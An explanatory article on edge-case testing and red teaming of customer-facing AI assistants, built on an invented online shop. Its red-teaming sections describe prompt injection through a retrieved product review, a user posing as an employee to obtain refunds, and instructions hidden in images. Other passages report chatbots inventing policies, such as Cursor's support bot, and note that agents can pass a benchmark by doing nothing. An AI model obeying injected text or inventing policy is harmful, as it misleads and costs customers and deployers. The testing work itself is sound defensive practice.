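# Edge-case testing and prompt updates for customer-facing AI assistants

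## The assistant, its parts and the cycle of testing and repair

A customer-facing AI assistant is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language, by chat, email or phone, and often acts on their accounts. It uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes a reply one fragment at a time. The company that runs the assistant is called the deployer. Most deployers rent the language model from a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and send text to it over an interface.

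A deployer usually cannot retrain a rented model. When the assistant gives a wrong answer, the deployer can rewrite the model's instructions, correct the documents it draws on, or block certain words and topics. To find wrong answers before customers do, the deployer tests the assistant on edge cases, which are unusual or difficult inputs on which it is more likely to fail. Testing and repair continue for as long as the assistant is in service, because products, policies and the model keep changing.

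### The parts, and who can change them

The example throughout is an invented online shop that sells household goods. Its assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month. The assistant may refund up to $50 without asking anyone, and it must apply the shop's return rule, which gives customers 30 days from delivery to send something back.

Suppose a customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The message first passes through a filter, a check outside the model that can stop or replace an input or an answer. The shop's software then assembles one long text. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions the shop gives the model before each conversation, such as "apply the 30-day rule" and "never promise a delivery date". The software then adds passages from the shop's documents, which a search has picked out because they resemble the customer's question.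 Last, it adds descriptions of the tools, which are functions the model can ask the software to run, followed by the conversation so far. The software sends all of this again at every turn because the model keeps no memory of the customer between turns.

The model returns more text, which may include a request, in a fixed format, to run a tool such as an order lookup. The model has no direct access to the order database, so the shop's code runs the lookup, adds the result (delivered nine days ago, $38) and sends everything back to the model, which may then output a refund request. Once the refund has gone through, the model writes a reply, another filter checks it, and the customer reads it. If the kettle had cost $80, the right outcome would have been a handoff, in which the conversation passes from the assistant to a human agent.

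| Part | In the shop | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes replies and tool requests | The provider trains, updates and retires it; the shop chooses which one to rent |
| System prompt | Return rule, refund limit, tone | The shop |
| Documents | Help pages, product pages, policies | The shop |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds | The shop |
| Filters | Checks on messages and replies | The shop, for its own; the provider may run others that the shop cannot adjust |
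| Handoff | Route to a human agent | The shop |

Providers often offer dated versions of a model, which stay fixed until the provider retires them. A shop that rents a model under a general name instead gets whichever version the provider currently serves under that name, so its assistant's behavior can change overnight without anyone at the shop changing anything.

The shop also has to choose whether to put each rule in the system prompt, in the code of a tool, or in both. The model usually follows a $50 refund limit stated in the prompt. If the refund tool also checks each refund against the limit, a customer cannot talk the assistant into issuing a larger one. But a tool that checks each refund separately would still allow three refunds of $50 on one $150 order. The return rule is harder to move into code. Counting 30 days is easy, but it takes judgment to decide whether a parcel counts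 as delivered when the courier left it with a neighbour who was about to go on holiday. The shop has an assistant partly so that its staff need not judge every such case.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

An ordinary software test checks that an input produces the one right output. For example, the refund code should return $38 for a full refund on a $38 order. If it does so today, it will do so tomorrow unless somebody edits the code. The shop should test its refund tool this way, but the assistant's replies need a different kind of test.

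Nobody can list every input an assistant will receive. The same complaint about a kettle may arrive misspelt, in Spanish, spread over six messages, or in the middle of a long message mostly about something else. Each version is a different input, and an assistant that handles one correctly can fail on another.

The same input can also give different answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and the software draws one, so two runs can differ by a single word and then reach opposite decisions. Some providers let deployers reduce this randomness, but small variations can remain because the provider's servers process requests in groups. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the assistant handles a case reliably. If it wrongly refuses the kettle refund one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and three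 tests have about a 73% chance of all missing it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The correct answer also depends on the shop's policy. "Yes, you can still return it" is right on day 25 at this shop but wrong at a competitor with a 14-day rule. A provider's test results for its model cannot show whether such an answer is correct, because the provider has never seen the shop's policy. Quite often the policy does not cover the case either. Someone writing a test about the parcel at the neighbour's house may discover that the shop never decided what should happen.

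### Three kinds of failure

Some failures are wrong answers to ordinary questions. A customer asks how long the return period is, as hundreds do every week, and the assistant answers 14 days because an old product page still lists that figure. These failures are the easiest to find because any decent sample of real conversations will contain them. An error in 1% of the shop's conversations affects 2,000 conversations a month.

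Mistakes on unusual questions are harder to catch. For example, a customer may have received the kettle as a gift, want the refund on their own card, and be writing on day 31 because of a postal strike. That combination may turn up twice a month or never. A test set is a stored collection of cases, each with a way to decide whether the assistant passed, and it will not contain this case if the shop built it from its most common questions. Each odd situation is rare, but there are so many of them that together they may make up a fair share of the traffic.

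Finally, some users provoke failures on purpose. For example, a user might claim to be a shop employee running a test and ask for a $50 refund on an order that arrived intact. These failures don't occur at a steady rate, as accidents might, because a user whose first attempt fails can try another wording, and one who finds a wording that works can reuse it or post it online. A weakness that nobody noticed in March could lead to a thousand refunds in April, costing the shop $50,000.

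The categories overlap in practice. A customer who misremembers the delivery date sends the same message as one who lies about it, and an assistant that looks up the date does not need to tell them apart.

### What failures cost

In the best-known legal case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct rule. Moffatt flew, applied, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

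Moffatt brought a claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and mostly won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It owed Moffatt a duty of care and gave inaccurate information without taking reasonable care, and Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

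A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it never produced. It also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran, and the conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the case is weak evidence about how language models fail. It is much better evidence about who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes. Rivers applied a standard of reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the decision records nothing from Air Canada about how it had checked the chatbot. How much testing would have been enough is still an open question.

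Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, lost customers after its support bot invented a policy. In April 2025 some subscribers found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to support, and in an email signed "Sam", the bot replied that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, where subscribers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit, confirmed that customers could use several machines, and wrote that a recent change to login security might have caused the logouts. The company then began to label support emails written by AI. The question was an awkward edge case because it sounded routine but arose from a new fault.

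A public body can have the same problem. New York City's chatbot, launched by the previous mayor's administration, told businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani singled it out for closure at a January 2026 press conference on the city's budget gap.

Regulators have mostly agreed with Rivers that a company is responsible for its software. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), US federal agencies declared that existing law covers automated systems as it does other practices. New York City has since acted on a similar principle, without needing a chatbot law, by suing the car-shopping site CarGurus over hidden fees, false advertising and an allegedly misleading AI chatbot. Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes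 Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026), which draws on city material, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had the lawsuit under way in October 2026.

On October 20, 2026, New York City proposed rules for automated customer service, including phone menus. A business that failed to tell consumers at the start that they were not dealing with a human would commit a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reported that the systems would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner", and that the rules would apply to any company doing business in the city. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) explains in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that a business with no route to a person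 would be presumed to be in violation but could rebut the presumption. His account is more qualified than news reports that presented the proposal as a right to talk to a person. The route should take a single step, such as pressing 0. When no agent is free, the business could offer an alternative, such as a callback within a stated time.

For a deployer that tests its assistant, the clause on wrong answers matters most. According to Brinsa, a deployer violates it by promising service and then repeatedly and unreasonably giving customers irrelevant or erroneous information, or menus that do not address their problem. One bad answer was enough for Moffatt, but New York's proposal concerns patterns of bad answers, which a deployer can measure. Sundaram lists fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. The total would depend heavily on how the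 department counts violations. If each affected conversation were a separate violation, a hundred of them would cost the shop $344,575.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department can also sue for restitution. On November 17, the law firm still listed the chatbot rule as a proposal, and public comments close on December 18. California is further along and stricter on handoffs. From January 1, 2027, businesses there must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, gives a limit of one business day for the scheduled callback. If one in twenty of the shop's customers asked for a person, there would be 10,000 handoffs a month, and the shop would have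 to test whether the assistant recognises these requests as well as whether it answers questions correctly.

### The cycle

The shop manages these risks in a repeating cycle. It tests the assistant on a set of cases, releases it to customers, and monitors complaints, ratings, handoffs and the conversations themselves. When something goes wrong, it identifies the part at fault, which might be an outdated help page, an ambiguous line in the system prompt, or a tool that returned the order date instead of the delivery date. It changes that part and adds the failed conversation to the test set. Then it runs the whole set again, including the cases that passed before, because a new sentence about late returns can easily disrupt how the assistant handles refunds.

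## Writing a set of edge cases

To add a failed conversation to its test set, the shop first has to turn it into a test case. The case has to specify what the order database contains and which rules apply, as well as the customer's message, because the correct answer depends on all three.

### What one case contains

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, by IBM researchers Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), gives a minimal definition of a case as a customer's situation and request, the behavior expected of the assistant, and the initial state of the database. A company that keeps its cases for years needs a few more entries. Here is a full case for the shop, in which a customer wants to return a kettle her brother gave her.

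| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Today is November 3. Order 48213 is a $38 kettle that Daniel Reyes bought with his card. It arrived on October 3, and there has been no refund. The customer is logged in as Ana Reyes, who has no orders of her own. |
| Customer's messages | Opens with "hi my brother got me a kettle, never opened it, can i send it back? want the money on my card". Gives the order number if asked. If refused, says it is only one day late and asks for an exception. |
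| Policy in force | Returns policy of September 1: 30 days from delivery; refunds go only to the card that paid; only human agents can make exceptions. |
| Required outcome | Ana learns that the return period ended on November 2. Once she asks for an exception, the conversation goes to a human agent. |
| Forbidden outcomes | Any refund; a promise that the agent will agree; telling Ana the price or her brother's card details. |
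| Severity | High for a refund or a leaked card detail; medium for a false promise or a missing handoff. |
| Origin | Adapted from a support ticket in which the customer wrote on day 12. |

The forbidden outcomes need their own entry because an assistant can give Ana the right explanation and refund her anyway. Actions that change an account deserve the most care. *SABER* (2025) separates them from lookups in τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service cases from the company Sierra. In the retail cases, each additional deviation in the number of account-changing actions cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model. Part of this effect comes from the grading, which compares the final database with a reference copy. But the shop would want to grade that way too, because a wrong refund costs far more than an unnecessary lookup.

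The required outcome describes how the conversation should end, but not the steps to get there. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this because assistants regularly find valid approaches that the test's author did not foresee. It also suggests checking that two experts, working separately, reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. If one of the shop's agents would offer Ana store credit and another would refuse, the shop has to settle its policy before it can use the case. Someone should also write one correct solution and run it through the grading to prove that an assistant can pass.

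Skipping these checks is risky, because even widely used public sets contain many faulty cases. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline cases, including answer keys that contradict the airline's own policy. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) report in *J-tau* that about 10% of the airline and retail cases were still invalid after others had revised τ-bench. Some did not specify which of several payment cards the customer wanted to use, so the assistant passed only if it happened to pick the right one. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% of its attempts on six faulty airline cases and 78% on repaired versions in Japanese, even though it did worse in Japanese than in English on the other airline cases.

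A second paper titled *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool use, describes a test case in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The assistant correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. It failed the test because the answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations. A deployer that trusted this case would have tried to fix an answer that was already correct.

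### Where cases come from

The shop's policies are the obvious place to start. Each rule yields at least two cases, one on either side of its limit, such as a return on day 30 and one on day 31, or a refund of $50 and one of $51. The shop needs both, because an assistant that refuses every return would pass the day-31 case.

Even carefully written sets can cover a policy thinly. Koren and colleagues used two language models to check the policy coverage of the 50 airline cases in τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. They counted a rule as covered if customers in at least three cases asked for something that would break it. The cases covered 31% of the rules according to one model and 46% according to the other.

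Written rules also leave out whatever their writers took for granted. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, support experts write the instructions for some assistants. *How Lyft Built a Self-Serve AI Agent Platform for Customer Support* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of instructions that covered a driver disputing a fare but not a driver changing the subject halfway through. Staff procedures fill some of these gaps, but experienced staff also follow unwritten habits.

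Past support tickets show what customers ask and how they word it. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) explains how the company turns one real transcript into one test case. A language model extracts the customer's story, manner and type of problem, and simulated tools supply matching order data. In one case, a polite but frustrated customer is missing three cookies and the pulled pork, and the store isn't answering the phone. Tickets cannot cover a product that the shop launches next week. The agent's answer in an old ticket may also have been wrong, or right only under an earlier policy, so testers should check it before using it as the required outcome.

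Failures in live use make good first cases, and Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple ones. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* that when DoorDash's assistant kept inventing facts and policies, the team built cases from the failed conversations and then tried dozens of ways of presenting order data to the model. Made-up facts and policies fell by 90% in simulation, and the improvement carried over to real customers. However, cases built this way cover only the failures somebody noticed. A customer who is wrongly told that the return period is 14 days may keep the product without complaining, so the error goes unrecorded.

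Practitioners disagree about writing tests for failures that have not happened yet. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on the subject, mostly advises against it. A language model can fail in endless ways, and effort spent on imagined errors is often wasted. Anthropic recommends writing tests for planned abilities before the assistant has them. The disagreement is only partial, because hamel.dev makes an exception for constraints that are clear in advance, such as never mentioning competitors. The shop's refund limit is that kind of constraint, and it is worth testing early because a mistake could mean wrongly issuing a $500 refund. The shop can wait to write tests for long-winded answers until they become a problem.

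Experts can invent situations that no log contains, such as a customer who sends back a different kettle in the original box. But a handful of invented cases gives false confidence. Red Hat, a software company, built an assistant for employees who need a new laptop and first tested it by hand on a few conversations. A small model with one long prompt seemed good enough. The team later learned from automated tests that it had fitted the prompt to those few conversations.

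A language model can write hundreds of cases in minutes, but according to hamel.dev, it tends to produce generic and repetitive questions when simply asked for test questions. The required outcomes also need checking. In generated airline cases, Koren and colleagues repeatedly found invented steps, missing requests for information, missing confirmations, wrong compensation and forbidden actions. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on 580 generated cases, reviewed every one by hand, and had to correct 101.

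### The grid and pairwise coverage

A grid gives the model more information than a bare request for test questions. The shop lists the ways conversations differ, which hamel.dev calls dimensions, and gives each a few values.

| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Return, refund, exchange, cancellation, damaged item, late parcel, product question, account problem | 8 |
| Customer's situation | Own purchase, gift, business order, buying for a parent, parcel left with a neighbour | 5 |
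| Policy boundary | Well inside the limit, just inside, just outside, far outside, not covered | 5 |
| Language | English, Spanish, French, Chinese | 4 |
| Tone | Polite, curt, angry, confused | 4 |
| Missing information | Nothing, order number, delivery date, product name | 4 |

Each case takes one value from every row. Ana's case is a gift return, just outside the limit, in polite English, without an order number. The guide recommends writing 20 such combinations by hand and then having a model propose more. The model then turns each combination into a customer's message in a separate step, which avoids repetitive wording.

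The full grid has 8 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 12,800 combinations. A seventh dimension with three values, such as chat, email and phone, would raise that to 38,400. Singh and colleagues combined 22 emotions with different degrees of politeness, urgency and trust to get 594 ways a customer could sound, which is more than the number of cases in their whole set.

Running this many conversations can be cheap. Red Hat estimated that a test run of 20 generated conversations plus some scripted ones cost $0.64, or at most about 3 cents per conversation. At that rate the shop could run its whole grid for about $400, though a stronger model would cost more. Someone also has to decide the correct outcome of every case, which would take 1,067 hours at five minutes each.

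The usual compromise is pairwise coverage. The shop chooses cases so that any two values from different rows of the table appear together in at least one case. The set will contain an angry gift recipient, a gift recipient who writes in Spanish, and an angry customer who writes in Spanish, but perhaps no angry gift recipient who writes in Spanish. This grid has 369 pairs, and each case covers 15 of them. A case can include only one of the 40 pairings of the eight requests with the five situations, so the set needs at least 40 cases, and 40 are enough for this grid.

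Cutting 12,800 cases to 40 makes sense if most faults depend on only one or two conditions. An assistant that misreads Spanish dates will probably do so whether the customer is angry or polite. A pairwise set can easily miss a fault that appears only when a request is in Spanish, involves a gift, and falls just past the limit. Forty cases contain at most 800 of the grid's 2,388 three-way combinations, about a third. The shop can add other combinations it worries about by hand.

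Some combinations make no sense, such as a product question just past the return limit. If most combinations are sensible, hamel.dev suggests generating all of them and filtering out those that aren't. Otherwise, a model can propose plausible combinations, though it will tend to miss the rare ones. Either way, the shop should check that the resulting cases cover every sensible pair.

The cases in the language row need more than machine translation. Yano and colleagues compared a machine-translated Japanese version of τ-bench with their own, which people had reviewed and adapted. GLM-5.2, the model used as the assistant, made 342 attempts at retail cases in each version. A language model that graded the conversations attributed 54 failures in the machine-translated version to the test itself, compared with 4 in the adapted one. The translated tool descriptions were in Japanese, but the tools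 still required English inputs. Customers' names were in English in the database but in Japanese script in the conversation, so lookups failed. A deployer who saw only the raw results might have concluded that its assistant was bad at Japanese.

### Finding faults and estimating a failure rate

A grid gives rare and common situations similar space, which helps the shop find faults but distorts how often customers run into them. The failure rate is the share of conversations in which a stated kind of failure occurs. To estimate it, the shop should draw conversations at random from its real traffic. If 6 out of 200 have that failure, the rate is roughly 3%. The same 200 conversations probably include no gift returns on day 31, so they are a poor way to find faults in how the assistant handles those returns.

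The shop can still get a rate from a set weighted toward hard cases if it knows what share of its traffic each group of cases represents. It multiplies each group's failure rate by that share and adds up the results. Suppose it runs 200 cases:

| Group | Share of traffic | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 80% | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Routine returns and refunds | 17% | 50 | 3 | 6% |
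| Requests near or past a policy limit | 3% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The assistant failed 34 of 200 cases, or 17%. At that rate, it would have 34,000 bad conversations a month. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of conversations gives 0.80 × 2% + 0.17 × 6% + 0.03 × 30% = 3.5%, or about 7,000 bad conversations. Half of the cases went to the third group, but the estimate depends most on the first group, routine questions. One more failure among those 50 cases would raise the estimate to 5.1%. A shop that mainly wants to estimate its failure rate should therefore use more of its cases for routine questions, even though most of them will pass.

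The calculation only works if the cases in each group resemble that group's real conversations. If an expert wrote the 100 hardest policy questions they could think of, the 30% applies only to those questions, and multiplying it by 3% doesn't make it a valid estimate for real conversations. For the same reason, hamel.dev warns that synthetic cases cannot show how common a failure is in real use. The sum also omits any group of conversations that has no cases.

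Traffic shares also change. If gift returns after Christmas raised the third group to 10% of traffic, and the share of routine questions fell by the same amount, the estimate would rise to 5.5% with no change in the assistant. Customers who provoke failures on purpose have no stable share to include in the sum.

DoorDash has compared simulated conversations with real ones. Gong and Bamba report that 46% of 302 simulated chats about order status ended in escalation, against 44% of 175 live ones, and conclude that the simulation was representative. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because with samples of this size the uncertainty on the two-point difference is about nine points either way. The escalation rates could also match even if simulated and real customers escalated for different reasons.

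### How Lyft and other teams build their sets

Lyft uses both kinds of set. In *Build Evals That Actually Matter*, Ung and Sharma (2026) describe cases that combine what the customer wants, the relevant account data and a persona, such as a loyal customer who is frustrated about earnings. If the right outcome is a concession, code checks whether the assistant made the expected tool call. A judge assesses whatever needs interpretation, using criteria for the specific task. For example, an assistant that should explain a policy before escalating fails if it escalates too early or keeps explaining when it should have escalated.

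The team starts with real support conversations, changes some of their conditions, puts the results into a fixed format, and generates more cases than it needs so that it can discard the bad ones. ZenML's *Building Production-Scale AI Agent Evaluation Systems for Customer Care*, a summary of another Lyft talk, adds that the software automatically combines account data, requests and personas, much like the grid above. It also reports that Lyft has 270,000 AI interactions a month.

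Lyft's assistant at first passed more than 90% of the time with simulated customers, which are language models that play the customer's part. This result was misleading because the simulated customers described their problems patiently in complete, polite sentences, while real customers were impatient and often sent only a word or two. Lyft then trained the simulator on its customers' actual messages, and the scores fell, though Ung and Sharma do not give the new figure. Lyft also added personas such as the "bypasser", who immediately demands a human.

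Lyft first tests a new assistant on 5% to 10% of real traffic and evaluates a sample of those conversations before the assistant serves everyone, according to Sharma.

Published set sizes vary widely, partly because they count different things:

| Source | Size |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, advice | 20–50 cases to start with |
| hamel.dev, advice | Often 100 or more once the set has grown |
| Red Hat | 20 generated conversations per nightly run; 100 or more for risky changes |
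| Warne and colleagues, DoorDash | More than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes |
| Ung and Sharma, Lyft | Thousands of examples, perhaps tens of thousands, as a design goal |

The advice in the first two rows is rules of thumb from a company that sells models and from two people who sell a course. Anthropic recommends starting small because early changes to an assistant have large effects, which a few cases can reveal. It accepts that a mature assistant may need a larger and harder set. Red Hat's experience supports this, since its runs of 100 or 200 conversations found no faults and its nightly runs then found intermittent ones. None of the three companies gives the proportion of ordinary to difficult cases in its set, so the shop has little to copy when choosing its own.

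### Keeping the set correct

Suppose the shop extends its return period to 60 days for Christmas. An assistant that now correctly accepts Ana's return will fail her case. If every case lists the policy it depends on, the shop can search for the affected cases and update their expected outcomes on the day the policy changes. It could instead keep the old policy in the test version of the system prompt, but then it would be testing an assistant that no customer uses.

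Dates cause similar trouble. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 cases, and it dropped some because their dates had passed, which made the requested actions impossible. Ana's case avoids this by fixing both today's date and the delivery date, as long as the shop's tools use the case's date for today and not the real one.

Duplicates build up when the shop adds every failed conversation to its test set. Thirty versions of the same complaint about a cracked kettle can dominate the score, so a set meant to find faults should keep only the versions that test something different. A random sample of traffic should keep them all, because the repetition shows how common the complaint is.

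It is harder to decide whether to keep cases that every version passes. hamel.dev recommends running them less often or retiring them, especially if grading them is expensive. Anthropic suggests moving them into a regression test that the deployer reruns after each change, with an expected pass rate near 100%. It seems sensible to decide by how serious a failure would be. The shop can drop its fifth question about opening hours, but it should keep the case in which a customer asks for a $500 refund, even after two years of passes, because a new model could fail it. Cases that no version passes also need checking. Anthropic says that with current models, they more often indicate a broken test than an incapable assistant.

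Removing thirty easy cases lowers the pass rate even if the assistant is as good as before. To compare two versions after such a change, the shop has to run both on the new set.

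## Searching for failures with red teams and simulated customers

A stored test set covers only situations that somebody has already met or imagined. A deployer can find new ones through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. People can do this by hand, or a language model can generate thousands of attempts. A model can also play ordinary customers through whole conversations, which exposes failures that nobody was trying to cause.

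### How a red-team exercise runs

The shop should first decide which harms it most wants to prevent, such as refunds it doesn't owe, a promise that a tribunal would hold it to, or bad advice about a kettle with a scorched cord. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend starting this way because, in their experience, working backwards from possible damage is more likely to turn up realistic problems than starting from attack techniques.

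They work on Microsoft's AI red team, which by October 2024 had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Some were models on their own, and others were systems that connect a model to other software, such as copilots and plugins. The shop's assistant would belong to the second group.

The next step is to list who might cause each harm, including customers who intend no harm. Microsoft's team imitates both attackers and ordinary users. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it than when an attacker does, and they note that most research overlooks such accidents. In one exercise, they posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one. The shop will have distressed customers too, such as a daughter trying to return something her late father ordered.

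Microsoft describes each threat under five headings. Here they are for a scammer and an honest customer at the shop:

| Heading | Meaning | Scammer | Honest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The whole product under test | Assistant, documents, tools and filters | The same |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | Someone who posts product reviews | A buyer whose three $38 kettles all arrived cracked |
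| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps to reproduce it | Hides an instruction in a review that the assistant later retrieves | Asks for the three refunds one at a time |
| Weakness | What makes the failure possible | The model treats retrieved text as an instruction | The refund tool checks each refund but not the total |
| Impact | The resulting damage | Other customers receive a link to a fraudulent site | The assistant pays out $114 without a human agent's approval |

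The scammer's column adapts one of Microsoft's examples, in which an instruction hidden in an email makes an inbox-summarizing assistant show its user a malicious link.

Testers then try these threats on a copy of the assistant. The copy has invented customers and orders but the same system prompt, documents, tools and filters as the live version. Testers change the wording and the language, spread a request over several messages, and repeat promising attempts because the same message can get different replies. For each attempt they save the trace, the full record of the conversation, including retrieved documents, tool calls and their results. They also note the versions of the model and the prompt so they can later tell whether a fix worked.

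A severity rating should account for how much one conversation can cost and how easily other people could repeat it. If a customer can get an undeserved $50 refund with wording that others could reuse, the failure counts as severe.

Each finding then becomes a saved test case, ideally with a few rewordings and an honest request that resembles the attack. If the shop stops the assistant from issuing several refunds in a row, it needs to check whether a buyer with three cracked kettles can still reach a human agent. Repairs can introduce new risks, so Microsoft tested and repaired its Phi-3 language models over several rounds.

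### Lessons from Microsoft's products

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tests for comparing models, can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm and harms that depend on how a company uses the model.

Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Many academic attacks use a model's internal calculations to find a harmful input, which usually requires full access to the model. Most attackers don't have that access, and neither does a deployer that rents the model. In one of Microsoft's tests, a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. A shop that lets customers send photos of damaged goods should test for this.

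The weak point may also be outside the model. In one video application, Microsoft's team found an outdated component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. A better model can make some attacks easier, because a model that follows instructions more reliably may also follow malicious ones. The shop should therefore repeat its red-team exercise when it upgrades the model.

These lessons are based on the judgment of experienced testers. The published account contains five case studies but does not compare how often simple and sophisticated methods succeeded across the 100 products.

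A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs. If a tester obtains undeserved refunds in 12 of 60 attempts, that 20% depends on the tester's skill and persistence. Like a score on any set of hard cases, it is not a rate for real traffic. The shop can measure how often a particular input succeeds by sending it many times, as Microsoft did when it sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times to look for gender bias. To forecast failures in service, the shop would also need to estimate how often customers send such inputs.

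An exercise that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the shop learns only that these testers, using these methods, found no failures in a week.

### Automated search

A language model can try far more inputs than a human team. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, describes the basic method. One model writes test questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier scores each answer for offensiveness. The researchers first asked a model for a list of questions to ask someone. Of the half a million questions they collected, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

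They then used these results to write harder questions. In one version, each new request to the question-writing model included five earlier questions as examples. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(10r), where r is the classifier's estimated probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 55 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.5. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the original ones and were about as varied.

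The researchers also trained the question-writing model directly, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The most aggressive version succeeded over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" It was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. A shop that ran such a search might collect a thousand failures with a single cause, so it should group similar failures before deciding what to fix.

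Automated search also found failures that a deployer would recognize, such as the chatbot giving out real people's and hospitals' phone numbers as its own contact details. Human testers and the question-writing model tended to find different problems. In a comparison set written by paid human adversaries, 36% of the questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the original machine-written questions. Innocent questions that lead to bad answers are especially useful to a shop because its honest customers might ask them.

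The shop can use the same loop with a different score. Ordinary code can check whether the assistant paid a refund that the policy did not allow. To catch false promises, the shop would need a judge, a language model that grades answers against written criteria. The search will also find conversations that score high only because the judge made a mistake, so someone should read the high-scoring conversations before acting on them.

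More recent tools search over whole conversations. Microsoft's open-source PyRIT generates variations of a starting prompt, runs published attack strategies (some over several turns), and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automated scoring good enough for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but they relied on experts to assess replies in fields such as medicine. *AMT-X* (2026) divides multi-turn attacks into phases and grades them with a checklist. *TAI3* (2025) tests whether agents correctly interpret what a user wants, which they can fail to do even without an attacker.

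### Simulated customers

In Sierra's τ-bench, a simulated customer talks to the agent under test. The customer has a goal the agent cannot see, such as exchanging a kettle for a larger one only if the new one costs less than $60. The agent has the company's policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and has to ask the customer for anything else it needs. When the conversation ends, a program checks the result.

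OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a continuously updated leaderboard from a company that routes requests to many model providers, gives the scoring rule for the airline cases:

score = database matches × required information given

Each run's score is the product of two factors, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the database matches the one that the reference solution produces, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required text. In one run, the agent correctly downgraded five reservations but scored 0 because it told the customer that this had saved $14,965, when the correct figure was $23,553.

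An agent can also easily satisfy the rule by doing nothing. If the right response is to refuse a cancellation, the agent passes as long as it doesn't change the database, even if it ignores the customer or hands every conversation to a person. The shop can catch this by also checking the replies and including similar cases in which the assistant has to act.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent. In its telecom cases, the customer has a simulated phone, and the agent may have to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode. The shop could do the same with a simulated kettle whose base needs resetting. Each case combines small faults, and each fault has code to create it, fix it and check whether the fix worked. The researchers combined 15 groups of faults into 2,285 cases and selected 114 for the test. Agents' success rates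 were about 20 points lower when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled every tool themselves.

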